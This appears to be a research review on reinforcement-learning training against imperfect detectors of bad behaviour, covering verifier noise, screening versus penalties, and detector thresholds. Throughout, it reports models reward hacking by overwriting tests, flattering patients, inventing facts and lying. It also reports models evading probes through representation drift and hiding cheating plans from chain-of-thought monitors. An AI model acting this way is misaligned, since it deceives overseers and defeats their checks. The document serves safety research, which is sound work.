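More recent work applies this to language models trained with verifiers, programs that check whether an answer is correct. Papers on verifiers reverse the names of the errors, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts (a miss, for a detector) and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects (a wrong flag). J is the same under both conventions.

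Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the share of bad outputs, p, changes under GRPO when the verifier supplies the whole reward:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the size of the training steps and σ is the spread of rewards within a group. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is positive, bad outputs die out. If it is zero, training drifts, and if it is negative, bad outputs take over. According to this model, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends, as long as J stays above zero. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding random errors to the checks on Python tasks, and found that the direction changed at J = 0.

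The derivation follows the average update and assumes that all errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. It also requires the model to sometimes produce a correct answer. Its basic form leaves out the limits that developers usually place on how far each update can move the model.

A positive J is enough in this theory because a bad output has no other source of reward. A safety detector usually corrects a reward that already favours cheating, so the penalty must also be large enough to outweigh that advantage. The simulated detector with 70% accuracy has a J of 0.4, but at a penalty of 3, hacking still earns more reward.

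The correction from Wang and colleagues suggests dividing the penalty by J, which restores the gap between honest work and hacking that a perfect detector would create. At 70% accuracy, J is 0.4, so the penalty of 3 becomes 7.5. Hacking then averages −1.75 and honest work −0.7. Honest work is ahead by 1.05, the same as with a perfect detector and a penalty of 3. But a correct solution that is wrongly flagged now scores −4, which makes individual updates much noisier.

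This adjustment would do nothing if the detector's verdict were the entire reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which cancels any correction that only shifts and rescales two reward values. They therefore applied their corrections after that step.

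One of their corrections needs only the false positive rate, f. It multiplies the update for an unflagged output by f and the update for a flagged one by f − 1. At an FPR of 5%, the weights are 0.05 and −0.95. Acceptable outputs then get an average weight of zero and bad ones get −J, so on average the model learns only by moving away from bad outputs. To estimate f, Cai and colleagues had a second verifier recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. In their tests on maths problems, both corrections performed almost as well as training without noise.

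### How well the predictions hold

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that models often tolerate a lot of random noise. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a maths benchmark when trained with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the two kinds of error separately in coding tasks. With both error rates at 5%, the best average test score during training was 0.892. Raising only the rate of wrong flags to 50% gave 0.896, and raising only the rate of misses to 50% gave 0.878. These are peak scores, mostly from single runs, so they can't establish which error is worse. They suggest that a high rate of one kind of random error need not ruin training.

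However, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Slower learning can also leave the model permanently worse if the developer stops training at a fixed point. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, the score was 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most of the errors were wrong flags and 14.6 when most were misses. J was the same in both cases, so it can't be the only factor.

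### When the errors follow a pattern

Many of the mistakes real detectors make are systematic. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. The checker had rejected most of these correct answers over language, formatting or notation. A model can learn to avoid such errors, unlike random ones, for example by changing its notation.

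Suppose a detector flags every detailed answer about virology and no vague ones. A detailed answer earns a reward of 1 before the penalty, a vague one earns 0.3, and the penalty is 1. The penalty reduces the detailed answer's reward to 0, so training makes vague answers more probable. If virology is 1% of the prompts, J barely changes.

If screening drops all the detailed virology answers from a group and the remaining vague ones have equal rewards, the group produces no update. The model doesn't learn to be vague, but it doesn't get better at virology either.

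Under a penalty, a detector that flags every virology answer, detailed or vague, can do less harm than one that flags only some. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so the model can learn to avoid the flag only if some of those answers aren't flagged. If all 16 lose 1 point of reward, the differences between them stay the same, and the model learns what it would have learned without a detector.

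Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested patterned verifier errors on sums of decimal numbers, where they could check every answer exactly. In one experiment, the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting symbol. The models stopped using the symbol, then learned the arithmetic, and ended up close to models trained without verifier errors.

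That result is less reassuring for a safety detector, because a model can do arithmetic just as well without a formatting symbol, but a biology student needs the detailed answer that the detector flags. Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that rejected correct answers in English. A model that responded by no longer using English could still get every sum right, so the loss wouldn't show up in its score.

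Misses can do much more damage when they follow a pattern. Imagine that 90% of hacks are of a kind the detector always catches, and 10% are of a kind it always misses. Its average recall is 90%. With a penalty of 3 and an FPR of 10%, the average hack earns 0.8, less than the 1.25 for honest work. But the hacks it catches earn 0.5 and the ones it misses earn 3.5, so training makes the second kind more common. Once that kind makes up more than a quarter of all hacks, the average hack earns more than honest work. Neither a larger penalty nor screening can prevent this, because the detector never flags these hacks.

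Egashira and colleagues produced this effect by making the verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with an accurate verifier solved 85.6% of the problems, compared with 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model mostly added the word to sound reasoning, but with "python", it wrote code it couldn't run and then made up the output.

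The error rate at the start of training didn't predict which of these would happen. The damage depended on how often the model already used the word and how much extra reward the word brought. A word that made the verifier accept wrong answers only half the time brought too little extra reward for the model to exploit it.

Misses can also follow a pattern that the model can't exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied coding tests that accepted some wrong programs but still had a positive J. As Rad and colleagues' theory predicts, wrong programs didn't become more common in any of the three model families tested. But in one run, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks. Training was rewarding bugs in those tasks, which the average didn't show.

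A developer should therefore check the penalty condition for each known kind of bad output, using the FPR for the subject where it occurs. In the coding example, a penalty of 3 works against a hack only if the detector's recall on that hack is at least 65 percentage points above the FPR. At an FPR of 5%, the detector must catch more than 70% of each kind of hack. An average recall of 90% doesn't guarantee this, and no test can measure recall on a hack that nobody has seen.

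## Experiments that compare dropping with penalising

The calculations in the previous section favour a large penalty over screening, but they assume that a detector's error rates stay the same while the model trains. Wong and colleagues tested real detectors, whose error rates can change. They trained a small model on tasks with a known loophole, varying the detector and the response to a flag across 670 runs.

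### How the experiments worked

The model was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning, so a judge had only the answer to grade. In each task, the model could earn reward through a shortcut that the researchers had not prompted or fine-tuned it to use.

| Task | What earns reward | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Passing the problem's tests | Overwriting the function that runs the tests |
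| Medical chat | Agreeing with a physician's answer or, for half the reward, with the patient's suggestion | Endorsing a patient's wrong diagnosis |
| Biography | Many facts (counted double), a high share of true ones, and good writing | Inventing facts |

The same setup can lead to hacking in one run and not in the next. The researchers therefore ran each setup ten times with different random seeds, which change the order of the training problems. A coding run failed if hacks came to outnumber correct answers, or if the model degenerated, meaning it gave less than half as many correct answers as before training. After each run, they closed the loophole and measured how many new problems the model could solve, so a method couldn't score well by ruining the model.

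The probes were trained on data unrelated to the tasks. The coding probe was trained on examples of deception, the medical probe on flattery and the biography probe on invented facts. A developer who doesn't know which hack to expect would be in a similar position.

Wong and colleagues compared screening against two kinds of penalty. A proportional penalty grows with the detector's score, so almost every rollout loses some reward. A thresholded penalty subtracts the same amount from every flagged rollout, and its standard size equals the reward for a correct answer.

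### Accuracy before training was a poor guide

Most coding runs still ended in hacking when they used a standard probe or judge with a thresholded penalty. After 400 steps of training, models trained with the judge solved only slightly more problems than before, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer.

Before training, the probe classified 76% of coding answers correctly and the judge 86%. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy and random errors prevented hacking and preserved the model's coding ability as well as or better than real detectors of the same or higher accuracy. Matching a detector that mostly fails shows little, but the result fits the earlier point about patterned misses.

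A comparison of judges suggests the same thing. Two language models, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, each caught 67% of hacks before training, with false positive rates of 3.5% and 4.2%, so Qwen was very slightly better on those figures. Yet the models trained with GLM as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen. Wong and colleagues tried only four judges and say the pattern needs more testing.

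### How hard each method pushes

Wong and colleagues measured the detector's influence on the reward by dividing the average penalty by the average task reward over the first 20 steps. The model initially solves about 20% of the coding problems, so the average task reward is roughly 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 per answer. If a detector wrongly flags 9.6% of answers and each flag subtracts 3, the average penalty is 0.29, about a quarter of the task reward. If it flags 39.7%, the average penalty is 1.19, and the detector influences the reward more than the task does.

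Hacking was less common in setups where the detector had more influence (a correlation of −0.65). Neither half-size penalties nor penalties with a strict threshold reduced hacking. The break-even sum predicts this. In these runs, hacking earned more reward on average than not hacking, even with an occasional penalty, so the model had no need to evade the detector.

Stronger penalties also tended to do more damage to the probes. The researchers measured this by running the same text through the trained model and the original model and comparing the probe's scores. A lower score from the trained model means that it has changed internally in a way that hides the behaviour from the probe, which the researchers call representation drift. Under the standard penalty, the average drift was −0.24, measured as the change in a score that runs from 0 to 1. The correlation between drift and the detector's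 influence was also −0.24, which is weak, so the size of the penalty explains only a small part of the drift.

Screening with a probe produced no drift, probably because a screened rollout gives the model no information about the score, whereas a penalty directly rewards a lower score.

But screening didn't stop all the hacking, because the probes missed some hacks from the start and training still rewarded those. With judges, screening was no better than a penalty.

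### An earlier pilot

The same researchers had compared the two methods on the coding task a year earlier, in *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025). They ran each setup with three seeds for 200 steps. Hacking rose above 20% in four of the 15 runs with screening and one of the 15 with a penalty. This is weak evidence in favour of penalties, because if the methods were equally good, five failures would split at least this unevenly about a third of the time.

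Screening reduced coding ability less than penalising did. At the same detector accuracy, screened models had a solve rate 2.3 percentage points higher (± 2 points) than penalised ones. The researchers suggest that GRPO spreads a penalty over the whole answer, so a wrong flag also makes the model less likely to write any good code the answer contains.

Each method also failed in its own way. In one screening run, the detector became less accurate and dropped more than half of all rollouts, so the few hacks it missed had a large effect on each update. Five missed hacks are 2% of a full batch of 256 rollouts, but 9% if screening leaves 56.

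The penalty failed in a run with a simulated detector that was 90% accurate. Hacks earned an average reward of 0.8, which is less than honest work earns on a typical problem. But an honest attempt at a problem the model can't solve earns only 0.5, so hacking still earned more on the hardest problems. *Steering RL Training* calculates that a penalty of 4 would have reduced the average reward for a hack to −0.1. But a wrongly flagged correct solution would then earn −0.5, less than a program that compiles and does nothing.

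With a penalty, the pilot's probe reduced hacking to 0% in all three runs, a much better result than the later study's probe achieved. The pilot's probe was trained on real hacks of the kind the model was about to discover, whereas the later coding probe was trained on general examples of deception. When Wong and colleagues tried a probe trained on real hacks in the longer runs, it also suppressed hacking on new seeds, but drift in those runs averaged −0.32. The pilot measured hacking and accuracy but not drift, so similar drift could have gone unnoticed.

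### Why perfect labels weren't enough for screening

Wong and colleagues also screened with perfect labels, which removed every hack from the updates. Four of the ten runs still ended in hacking.

The definition of a hack explains this result. An answer counted as a hack only if it overwrote the tests, passed its own version and failed the real tests. An answer that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem was labelled "correct", so training kept rewarding some answers that overwrote the tests.

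A count with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems whether or not it overwrites the tests, and compare 100 answers of each kind:

| | Honest answers | Answers that overwrite the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20, earning 3.5 each | 20, earning 3.5 each |
| Wrong | 80, earning 0.5 each | 80 hacks, earning 3.5 each |
| Average with no monitor | 1.1 | 3.5 |
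| Average after screening the hacks | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Average with a penalty of 3 on the hacks | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Screening removes answers that overwrite the tests only if their solutions are wrong. The remaining answers that overwrite the tests are all correct, so as a group they look far better than honest answers, whose failures stay in the batch. The update therefore reinforces overwriting the tests, even though it includes no hacks. On the next hard problem, overwriting the tests produces a hack, and screening does nothing to discourage it. A penalty keeps the wrong answers in the comparison, so overwriting the tests brings no advantage.

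The two kinds of answer were closely linked in the pilot. Models trained without a monitor hacked on 79% of test problems, and on another 14% they gave a correct answer but also overwrote the tests.

With perfect labels, the pilot's screened models hacked only 0.9% of the time, and its penalised models hardly at all. These results are consistent with the later failures. If 40% of screening runs fail, three runs in a row will still all succeed about 22% of the time, and the pilot's runs were half as long. *Steering RL Training* had already reported a slow rise in hacking under screening.

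The obvious fix is to flag every answer that overwrites the tests. Under the original label, the table's 20 correct answers that do this would then be false positives. A developer who judged the detector by its false positive rate would count this as a defect, even though flagging those answers is what breaks the model's habit of overwriting tests.

### When over-flagging helps

Wrong flags of this kind may explain an odd result in the pilot. Training with a penalty from the probe prevented all hacking, even though the probe was right only about 80% of the time during training. With a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time, hacking emerged in one run in three. The researchers suggest that the probe may have reacted to early signs of hacking that the label left out. If so, wrong flags can help when they catch early steps towards the bad behaviour.

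For the final experiments on medical chat and biographies, Wong and colleagues lowered the thresholds, replaced some of the hardest training examples with easier ones, used more capable judges, and switched the probes from penalties to screening. The table shows the probes' error rates before training and how much hacking changed compared with no monitor.

| Probe | FPR | Recall | Change in hacking |
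|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, standard | 10.4% | 18% | none |
| Medical chat, improved design | 48.1% | 75% | −22.4 points |
| Biography, standard | 27.1% | 62% | none |
| Biography, improved design | 32.2% | 68% | −9 points |

The improved medical probe wrongly flagged almost half of all acceptable answers. That error rate would be unacceptable in a chat product, but using the probe in training reduced hacking to the level of models that had never had the loophole. The models trained with it scored only 1.2 points lower on medical performance than those trained without a monitor.

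The arithmetic of screening makes this less surprising. At the standard threshold, screening keeps 82% of hacks and 90% of acceptable answers, so it hardly changes their proportions. At the lower threshold, it keeps 25% of hacks and 52% of acceptable answers, which roughly doubles the ratio of acceptable answers to hacks, but the developer then needs about 1.9 times as many rollouts to keep the same number of acceptable answers.

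The biography probe had a bigger gap between recall and FPR, but it did worse. As hacking increased, its recall on the new inventions fell to about 30%. If its FPR stayed near 32%, it was then flagging honest and invented biographies at about the same rate, so changing the threshold or penalty would help little. Screening and easier examples made results slightly worse for this probe, so screening isn't better for every probe.

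Judges did better in both tasks. The improved design cut hacking by 23.2 points in medical chat with no loss of performance, and by 86.2 points in the biographies, where both the lower threshold and the more capable judge were essential. But the judge didn't fully restore what the model could have learned. The share of true facts was 0.32, compared with 0.11 without a monitor and 0.49 when the reward had no loophole.

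Easier problems also reduced hacking without a monitor. In the coding task, all ten unmonitored runs on the standard problems ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on an easier set, where the model could already solve about half the problems. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier set made almost no difference, so the model wasn't just learning the hack more slowly.

A developer who wants a sensitive threshold still has to know its false positive rate (FPR) on the actual task. The researchers set the coding probe's thresholds on their deception data, aiming for FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%. On coding answers, the real rates were 0.8%, 9.6% and 39.7%. The rate was close to the target at the strictest threshold but about four times the target at the loosest, so a developer can't correct the error with a single multiplier. Judges return whole numbers, so they can't be set to some FPRs.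 In the coding task, the strictest usable threshold for one judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, gave an FPR of 11.1% when the target was 5%.

### When over-flagging does damage

Wrong flags are more dangerous when flagged outputs are penalised than when they are dropped. Wong and colleagues describe one coding run with a thresholded penalty, using the probe's loosest threshold. At the start, the probe flagged about 60% of answers, all wrongly, because the model never started hacking. By the end of training it flagged almost nothing, and anyone watching the run would have seen a good model and a detector that had become more accurate.

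The researchers then tested the probe on a stored set of real hacks. Its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%, so it missed nearly five times as many hacks as before. The model had learned to avoid false alarms by shifting its activations away from whatever the probe measures, and this shift also hid real hacks. If the company used that probe to monitor the finished model, it would be relying on a weakened detector with no visible sign of the problem.

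This was a single run, and the researchers report it as a warning. But a large number of wrong flags, with a penalty for each, is enough to start the problem even without dishonest behaviour.

Proportional penalties had a more visible side effect. At double the standard weight, 40% of runs degenerated. The model typically wrote short, valid programs that didn't attempt the problem, such as one that returned its input unchanged. A few runs produced blank space or garbled text.

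Suppose the penalty is 6 times the detector's score. A program that returns its input gets a score of 0.03, and every serious attempt gets 0.5. The rewards are then:

- useless program: 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32
- serious attempt that fails: 0.5 − 3 = −2.5
- serious attempt that succeeds: 3.5 − 3 = 0.5

If the model solves one problem in five, serious attempts average −1.9, and the update makes the useless program more likely. In the example the researchers examined, this happened around step 250. Nearly all the flagged answers were false positives, so the model gave up on the task mainly because of wrong flags.

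A thresholded penalty is less prone to this, because an honest answer with a middling score usually loses nothing. Degeneration was rare overall, affecting 12 of the 670 runs, all in the coding task. Two of those 12 came from a different way of scoring partly correct programs.

### Other evidence on filtering

Screening can leave behind more than a habit in the code. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) studied GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in a setup where it reasoned before answering. The researchers gave it programming problems in which one of the listed tests was wrong. The model could pass every test only by adding a special case for the wrong one, which counted as a hack.

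The experiment had four steps:

1. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, chose ones that weren't hacks and removed any that had slipped through.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining 146 examples, but deleted the prompt that had encouraged hacking.
4. They tested it on new problems of the same kind.

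The fine-tuned model hacked more than the original, although every answer it had trained on was honest. But the reasoning before those answers mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In some examples, the model considered adding a special case and then solved the problem properly.

Mislabelled examples probably don't explain the result. The researchers inspected many of the answers by hand and removed two or three hacks that their judge had missed. They also saw the effect in a multiple-choice version, which doesn't need a judge to identify hacks.

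Hacking fell when the researchers kept the encouraging prompt during fine-tuning. That version is much closer to ordinary screening, in which the model trains on the same prompts that produced its answers. The experiment therefore shows that honest answers can pass on a tendency to hack if they were generated under encouragement to hack that the developer then removes for fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that filtering usually backfires.

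The same 146 examples also increased hacking in GPT-4o. They reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. A model that already reasons about the tests constantly may learn little from such reasoning and more from the honest endings. But in every model, fine-tuning without the prompt led to more hacking than fine-tuning with it.

Azarbal and colleagues agree with Wong and colleagues on the main point, that a label on the outcome doesn't show how the model got there. Unlike Wong and colleagues, they fine-tuned on a fixed set of examples and used no reinforcement learning. They don't believe this mechanism explains why leading models hack today. They also didn't test fine-tuning on the answers alone, which would show whether the reasoning is responsible.

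Filtering has worked better when done early enough. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that fine-tuning had made prone to hacking. Removing all hacks from the fine-tuning examples kept hacking near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed. A fixed penalty during reinforcement learning also worked. All the remedies kept hacking below 20%, but only these two preserved the model's ability to do the task honestly. Both required knowing reliably which outputs were hacks, though the filter needed this only once, for a fixed set of examples.

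MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a different harm in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They looked at emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to cheat on tests can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. According to *Steering RL Training*, the Anthropic team found that penalties based on perfect labels were effective against this spread. That agrees with the pilot's result for perfect labels, but in a much larger model. However, few developers have perfect labels, and if they did, they could often correct the reward itself.

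### Choosing between screening and a penalty

These results suggest a procedure, although nobody has tested it as a whole:

1. Look for the habit behind the hack. Take a sample of high-reward outputs that the detector doesn't flag, and check how many contain the suspicious step. If many do, widen the definition of a bad output before choosing a response, because screening will otherwise reinforce that step.
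2. Measure the FPR on the training task. If the model hardly ever hacks at the start, nearly every flag in the first 20 steps is wrong, so the flag rate is a good estimate. In the coding task those steps provide about 5,000 rollouts.
3. Compare what cheating earns with what honest work earns, including on problems the model can't yet solve. If honest work usually earns more, screening may be enough. If cheating earns more, a penalty is the better choice unless recall is very high.
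4. Take the type of detector into account. With a probe, start with screening and a sensitive threshold, since this avoids the drift that penalties cause. With a judge, a thresholded penalty is the more natural start, because screening showed no advantage, and the most capable judge the developer can afford is probably worth its price.
5. Set the size of the penalty from the measured error rates. If the average penalty exceeds the average reward for the task, the model may learn mainly to please the detector. Easier problems or a better detector are then safer than a still larger penalty.
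6. Run several seeds and watch more than the hack rate. A screening rate above 50% is a warning, and so is a sudden fall in correct answers. With a probe, the developer should also retest recall on a stored set of real hacks, because the run with the loose threshold looked healthy by every other measure.

Steps 3 and 4 can conflict. If cheating earns a high reward and the only detector is a probe, screening may let the hack through, while a penalty may make the probe less reliable. The penalty is therefore riskier for a developer who needs the probe later to monitor the finished model than for one who has other detectors in reserve.

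### Limits of the evidence

Most of the numbers come from Qwen3-4B, a very small model by current standards, with its reasoning turned off. Wong and colleagues point out that larger models may show more sophisticated behaviour during training, and that probes for them may be harder to train. Their judges were also far larger than the model they graded, an advantage a company doesn't have when it trains its best model.

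Screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs, and four of ten runs with the strongest penalties degenerated. Ten seeds are more than most studies of this kind use, but four failures in ten are still compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so neither result is a good forecast for another project.

The tasks were also unusually convenient because each had one main loophole, which the researchers already knew about and could check for in every answer. For the medical and biography tasks, they used labelled examples to choose the thresholds. In a large commercial training run, several hacks may develop at once, and the developer may have no examples of any of them when setting the threshold.

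## When training against a detector makes it unreliable

Penalizing flagged outputs rewards the model for any change that lowers the detector's score, whether it behaves better or misbehaves in a way the detector doesn't catch. In the coding task, an honest solution and a hack the detector misses both earn the full reward of 3.5, so training makes both more likely.

Whether honest solutions or undetected hacks become more common depends partly on how often the model already produces each. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts at easy problems, the model writes 400 honest solutions and 5 hacks that the detector misses. Nearly all the reinforcement goes to the honest solutions. If the model also writes 5 undetected hacks in 1,000 attempts at problems it can't solve, those hacks get all the reinforcement.

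If misbehaviour that the detector misses gets more reward than honest work, being rare at first only delays its spread. Whether it becomes the model's main behaviour depends on the detector's recall, how far the developer lets the model move from its starting point, how freely the model can try new answers, and whether the detector reads the model's answers, written reasoning or activations.

### The first prominent case

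The best-known example is *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, which OpenAI researchers published in March 2025. Baker and colleagues trained a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, on coding tasks with flaws it could exploit. The reward fell if a second language model found a plan to cheat in the chain of thought. The researchers used the true labels only to evaluate the result.

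A little of this training made the model behave better. With more training, it still cheated at a significant rate, but its chain of thought no longer showed its plan to cheat. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen fewer alarms and concluded that the penalty had worked.

This is worse than a penalty that has no effect, because the model still cheated and the monitor could no longer catch much of it. When a model cheats openly, the developer has a chance to notice and repair the task.

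According to Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, the hacks in that experiment probably gained little from extra reasoning. The model could therefore stop mentioning them and still carry them out, which may not be possible for misbehaviour that takes long planning.

### How good the detector has to be

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, measured how often a model lies after training with detectors of different quality. They built about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a lie. In one example, an internal log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the lie denies it.

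The experiment imitates a company with two kinds of people labelling its training data. Cheap labellers prefer the lie because they don't notice it, and expensive ones always catch it. Cundy and Gleave simulated both:

1. Expensive labellers check 5% of the examples, and the researchers train a probe on the results.
2. The probe scores the remaining answers, and an expensive labeller reviews every flagged one.
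3. A truthful answer is worth 1, a lie that the probe catches is worth −1, and a lie that it misses is worth 2.
4. The researchers train a reward model to predict the labellers' preferences, and then train Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, to score well on it.

With a recall of r, the average lie is worth 2 × (1 − r) − r, or 2 − 3r, which is less than the 1 for a truthful answer when recall exceeds one third. On this calculation, a recall of 57% should be more than enough, because the average lie would be worth only 0.29.

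The results were very different. The last three rows below come from 100 questions each, so the percentages are rough.

| Training | Detector's recall | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

Average recall is misleading because training can change which lies the model tells. A detector with 57% recall misses 43% of the lies in the dataset, and GRPO can steer the model towards lies like those, each of which earns a reward of 2. The trained models evaded the detector used in their own training almost every time.

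The change from honesty to lying was also abrupt. When recall fell below roughly 70%, more than 85% of the answers from GRPO-trained models were lies. A developer who measures a recall of 80% on stored examples could still be below that threshold in training, because recall on the answers the model learns to write may be 15 points lower.

The choice of threshold alone could put a run on either side of this boundary. The probe's recall was about 68% when Cundy and Gleave set it for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at 1%. With about 60,000 truthful answers, the looser setting adds about 540 reviews of wrong flags and nearly 14,000 reviews of real lies, which the system is meant to catch. In this setup, choosing the stricter threshold to spare reviewers a few hundred false alarms could leave the developer with a model that lies most of the time.

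High recall worked even though the detector missed some lies, partly because there were too few missed lies for the reward model to learn from. Out of 60,000 lies, a detector with 70% recall misses 18,000, while one with 95% recall misses 3,000. Cundy and Gleave tested this explanation by giving a second reward model the exact value of each answer, which made the difference between caught and missed lies easier to learn. GRPO then needed about 75% recall to produce mostly honest models, roughly 15 points more than before.

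That second reward model identified about 55% of the missed lies when recall was 70%, and about 35% when recall was 88%. Over the same range, the trained models' lying rate fell much more, from about 90% to about 25%, so Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's failure to identify missed lies explains the whole effect.

They recommend a detector recall above 90% on the relevant kind of data. This threshold may not hold for larger models, which they expect to learn from fewer examples of successful evasion, but lie-detecting probes were also slightly more accurate on larger models. In their tests on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all three sizes were mostly honest when recall was above 90%, and size had no clear effect when recall was lower.

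### How far the model may move

Many developers limit how much reinforcement learning can change a model. They reward it with

R − β × D

where R is the ordinary reward and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's answer probabilities differ from those of a reference model. A larger β makes it more expensive to move away from the reference.

Under this rule, the best strategy multiplies the reference model's odds of one answer over another by e^(G/β), where G is the difference between their rewards. In Cundy and Gleave's setup, a lie the detector misses gets a reward 1 higher than a truthful answer. Suppose the reference model writes one such lie for every million truthful answers. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, and about 2% of answers are lies. With β at 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of about 485 million, and the model tells about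 485 lies for every truthful answer.

The starting rate in this example is invented, but the experiment was similarly sensitive. When the detector's recall was about 70%, roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies at β below 0.05, and lying fell towards zero as β increased. When recall was about 90%, β made much less difference. At the lowest values of β, the answers also became repetitive, a visible sign that the model had moved too far.

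A large β protects against evasion only if the reference model is honest, and it also limits useful learning. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models have been using lower and lower values, so the β that worked here may not be practical for the largest training runs.

### How freely the model can experiment

GRPO gives the model a lot of information about the detector. In this experiment, the model wrote eight answers to each question and received a separate score for each, so training could favour the wording of a lie that scored better. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains the model to prefer the chosen answer in pairs written in advance, so the model never receives scores for its own wordings.

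DPO-trained models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic recall. At about 90% recall, the rate stayed below 10% for every value of β tested. As recall fell, lying increased gradually, roughly in line with how often the labels favoured lies. DPO therefore copied the labellers' mistakes without searching for better ways to exploit them.

The drawback is that DPO usually produces less capable models than methods like GRPO. The protection may also weaken if the developer repeats DPO with new answers from the partly trained model, because each round would train the model on which of its own answers passed.

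### When wrong flags give the detector away

Reviewing every flagged answer is expensive, so Cundy and Gleave also tried a version that gives each one −1 without a review, even if it is true. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, this saves 48,600 expensive labels, only 600 of which would have gone to truthful answers.

The cheaper version gave similar results at recalls between 50% and 90%, but lying increased again above 90%. To reach a recall above 99%, the probe needed a false-positive rate above 10%, so it would miss fewer than 600 lies but wrongly punish more than 6,000 truthful answers. Comparing those answers with the truthful ones that passed can teach the reward model what triggers the detector. The model trained with that reward model may then learn to evade the detector instead of learning to be honest.

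The result is preliminary, and one unusually dishonest model may account for much of it. But it suggests that a developer who lowers the detector's threshold to catch more lies should have someone remove the incorrect flags before training on the flagged outputs.

### What the detector reads

For their main results, Cundy and Gleave ran the trained model's text through the original model and applied their probe to the original model's activations. Training could therefore help the model evade the probe only by changing the text it wrote. A probe that reads the trained model's own activations can also fail if training changes how the model represents the same text internally.

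Developers can train against such a probe in two ways. The first is to penalise flagged answers, which lowers their reward but provides no information about which activations caused the flag. The second is to add the probe's score directly to the quantity that training minimises. Each update then calculates how each of the model's weights affects the score and adjusts them to lower it, which can accidentally disable the probe far more precisely than a penalty can.

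Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) studied both methods with deception probes. Wong and colleagues describe the results as mixed, because either method can lead to honesty or to obfuscation, in which the model hides the behaviour from the probe. Contrary to Taufeeque and colleagues, they found that ordinary penalties were enough to change a model's activations in this way. The experiments differed in several respects, so the disagreement may be due more to the tasks than to the probes.

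Written reasoning is also vulnerable because a model can often reach the same answer after writing something different, as Baker and colleagues' model did. Many developers therefore try to base the reward only on the final answer, not on the chain of thought.

Keeping the reasoning out of the reward reduces the pressure on it but may not fully protect it. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought*, found that training on outputs alone can also make the reasoning less revealing. This is plausible because the same network writes both, so a habit it learns for its answers can spread to its reasoning. Harmless-sounding reasoning may also tend to precede answers that pass the monitor, and the training update reinforces the reasoning along with the answer.

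### When the detector keeps working

Results in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, by Kaufmann and colleagues, suggest that rewarding the chain of thought doesn't make it harder to monitor if that reward is aligned with, or orthogonal to, the reward for the answer. The two are aligned if the reasoning that earns the most reward also leads to the answer that earns the most. They are orthogonal if neither has much bearing on the other, as when a developer rewards reasoning for being easy to read. They conflict if cheating raises the reward for the answer but describing the cheat lowers the reward for the reasoning.

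A developer can apply this distinction before training by asking whether the model could get more reward by hiding something. If honest work already gets the most reward, penalising the occasional bad plan gives the model little incentive to evade the detector. But developers usually add a safety detector because the existing reward favours something they don't want, in which case the two rewards conflict. The developer can remove that conflict by correcting the flaw in the existing reward, but not by adding a penalty.

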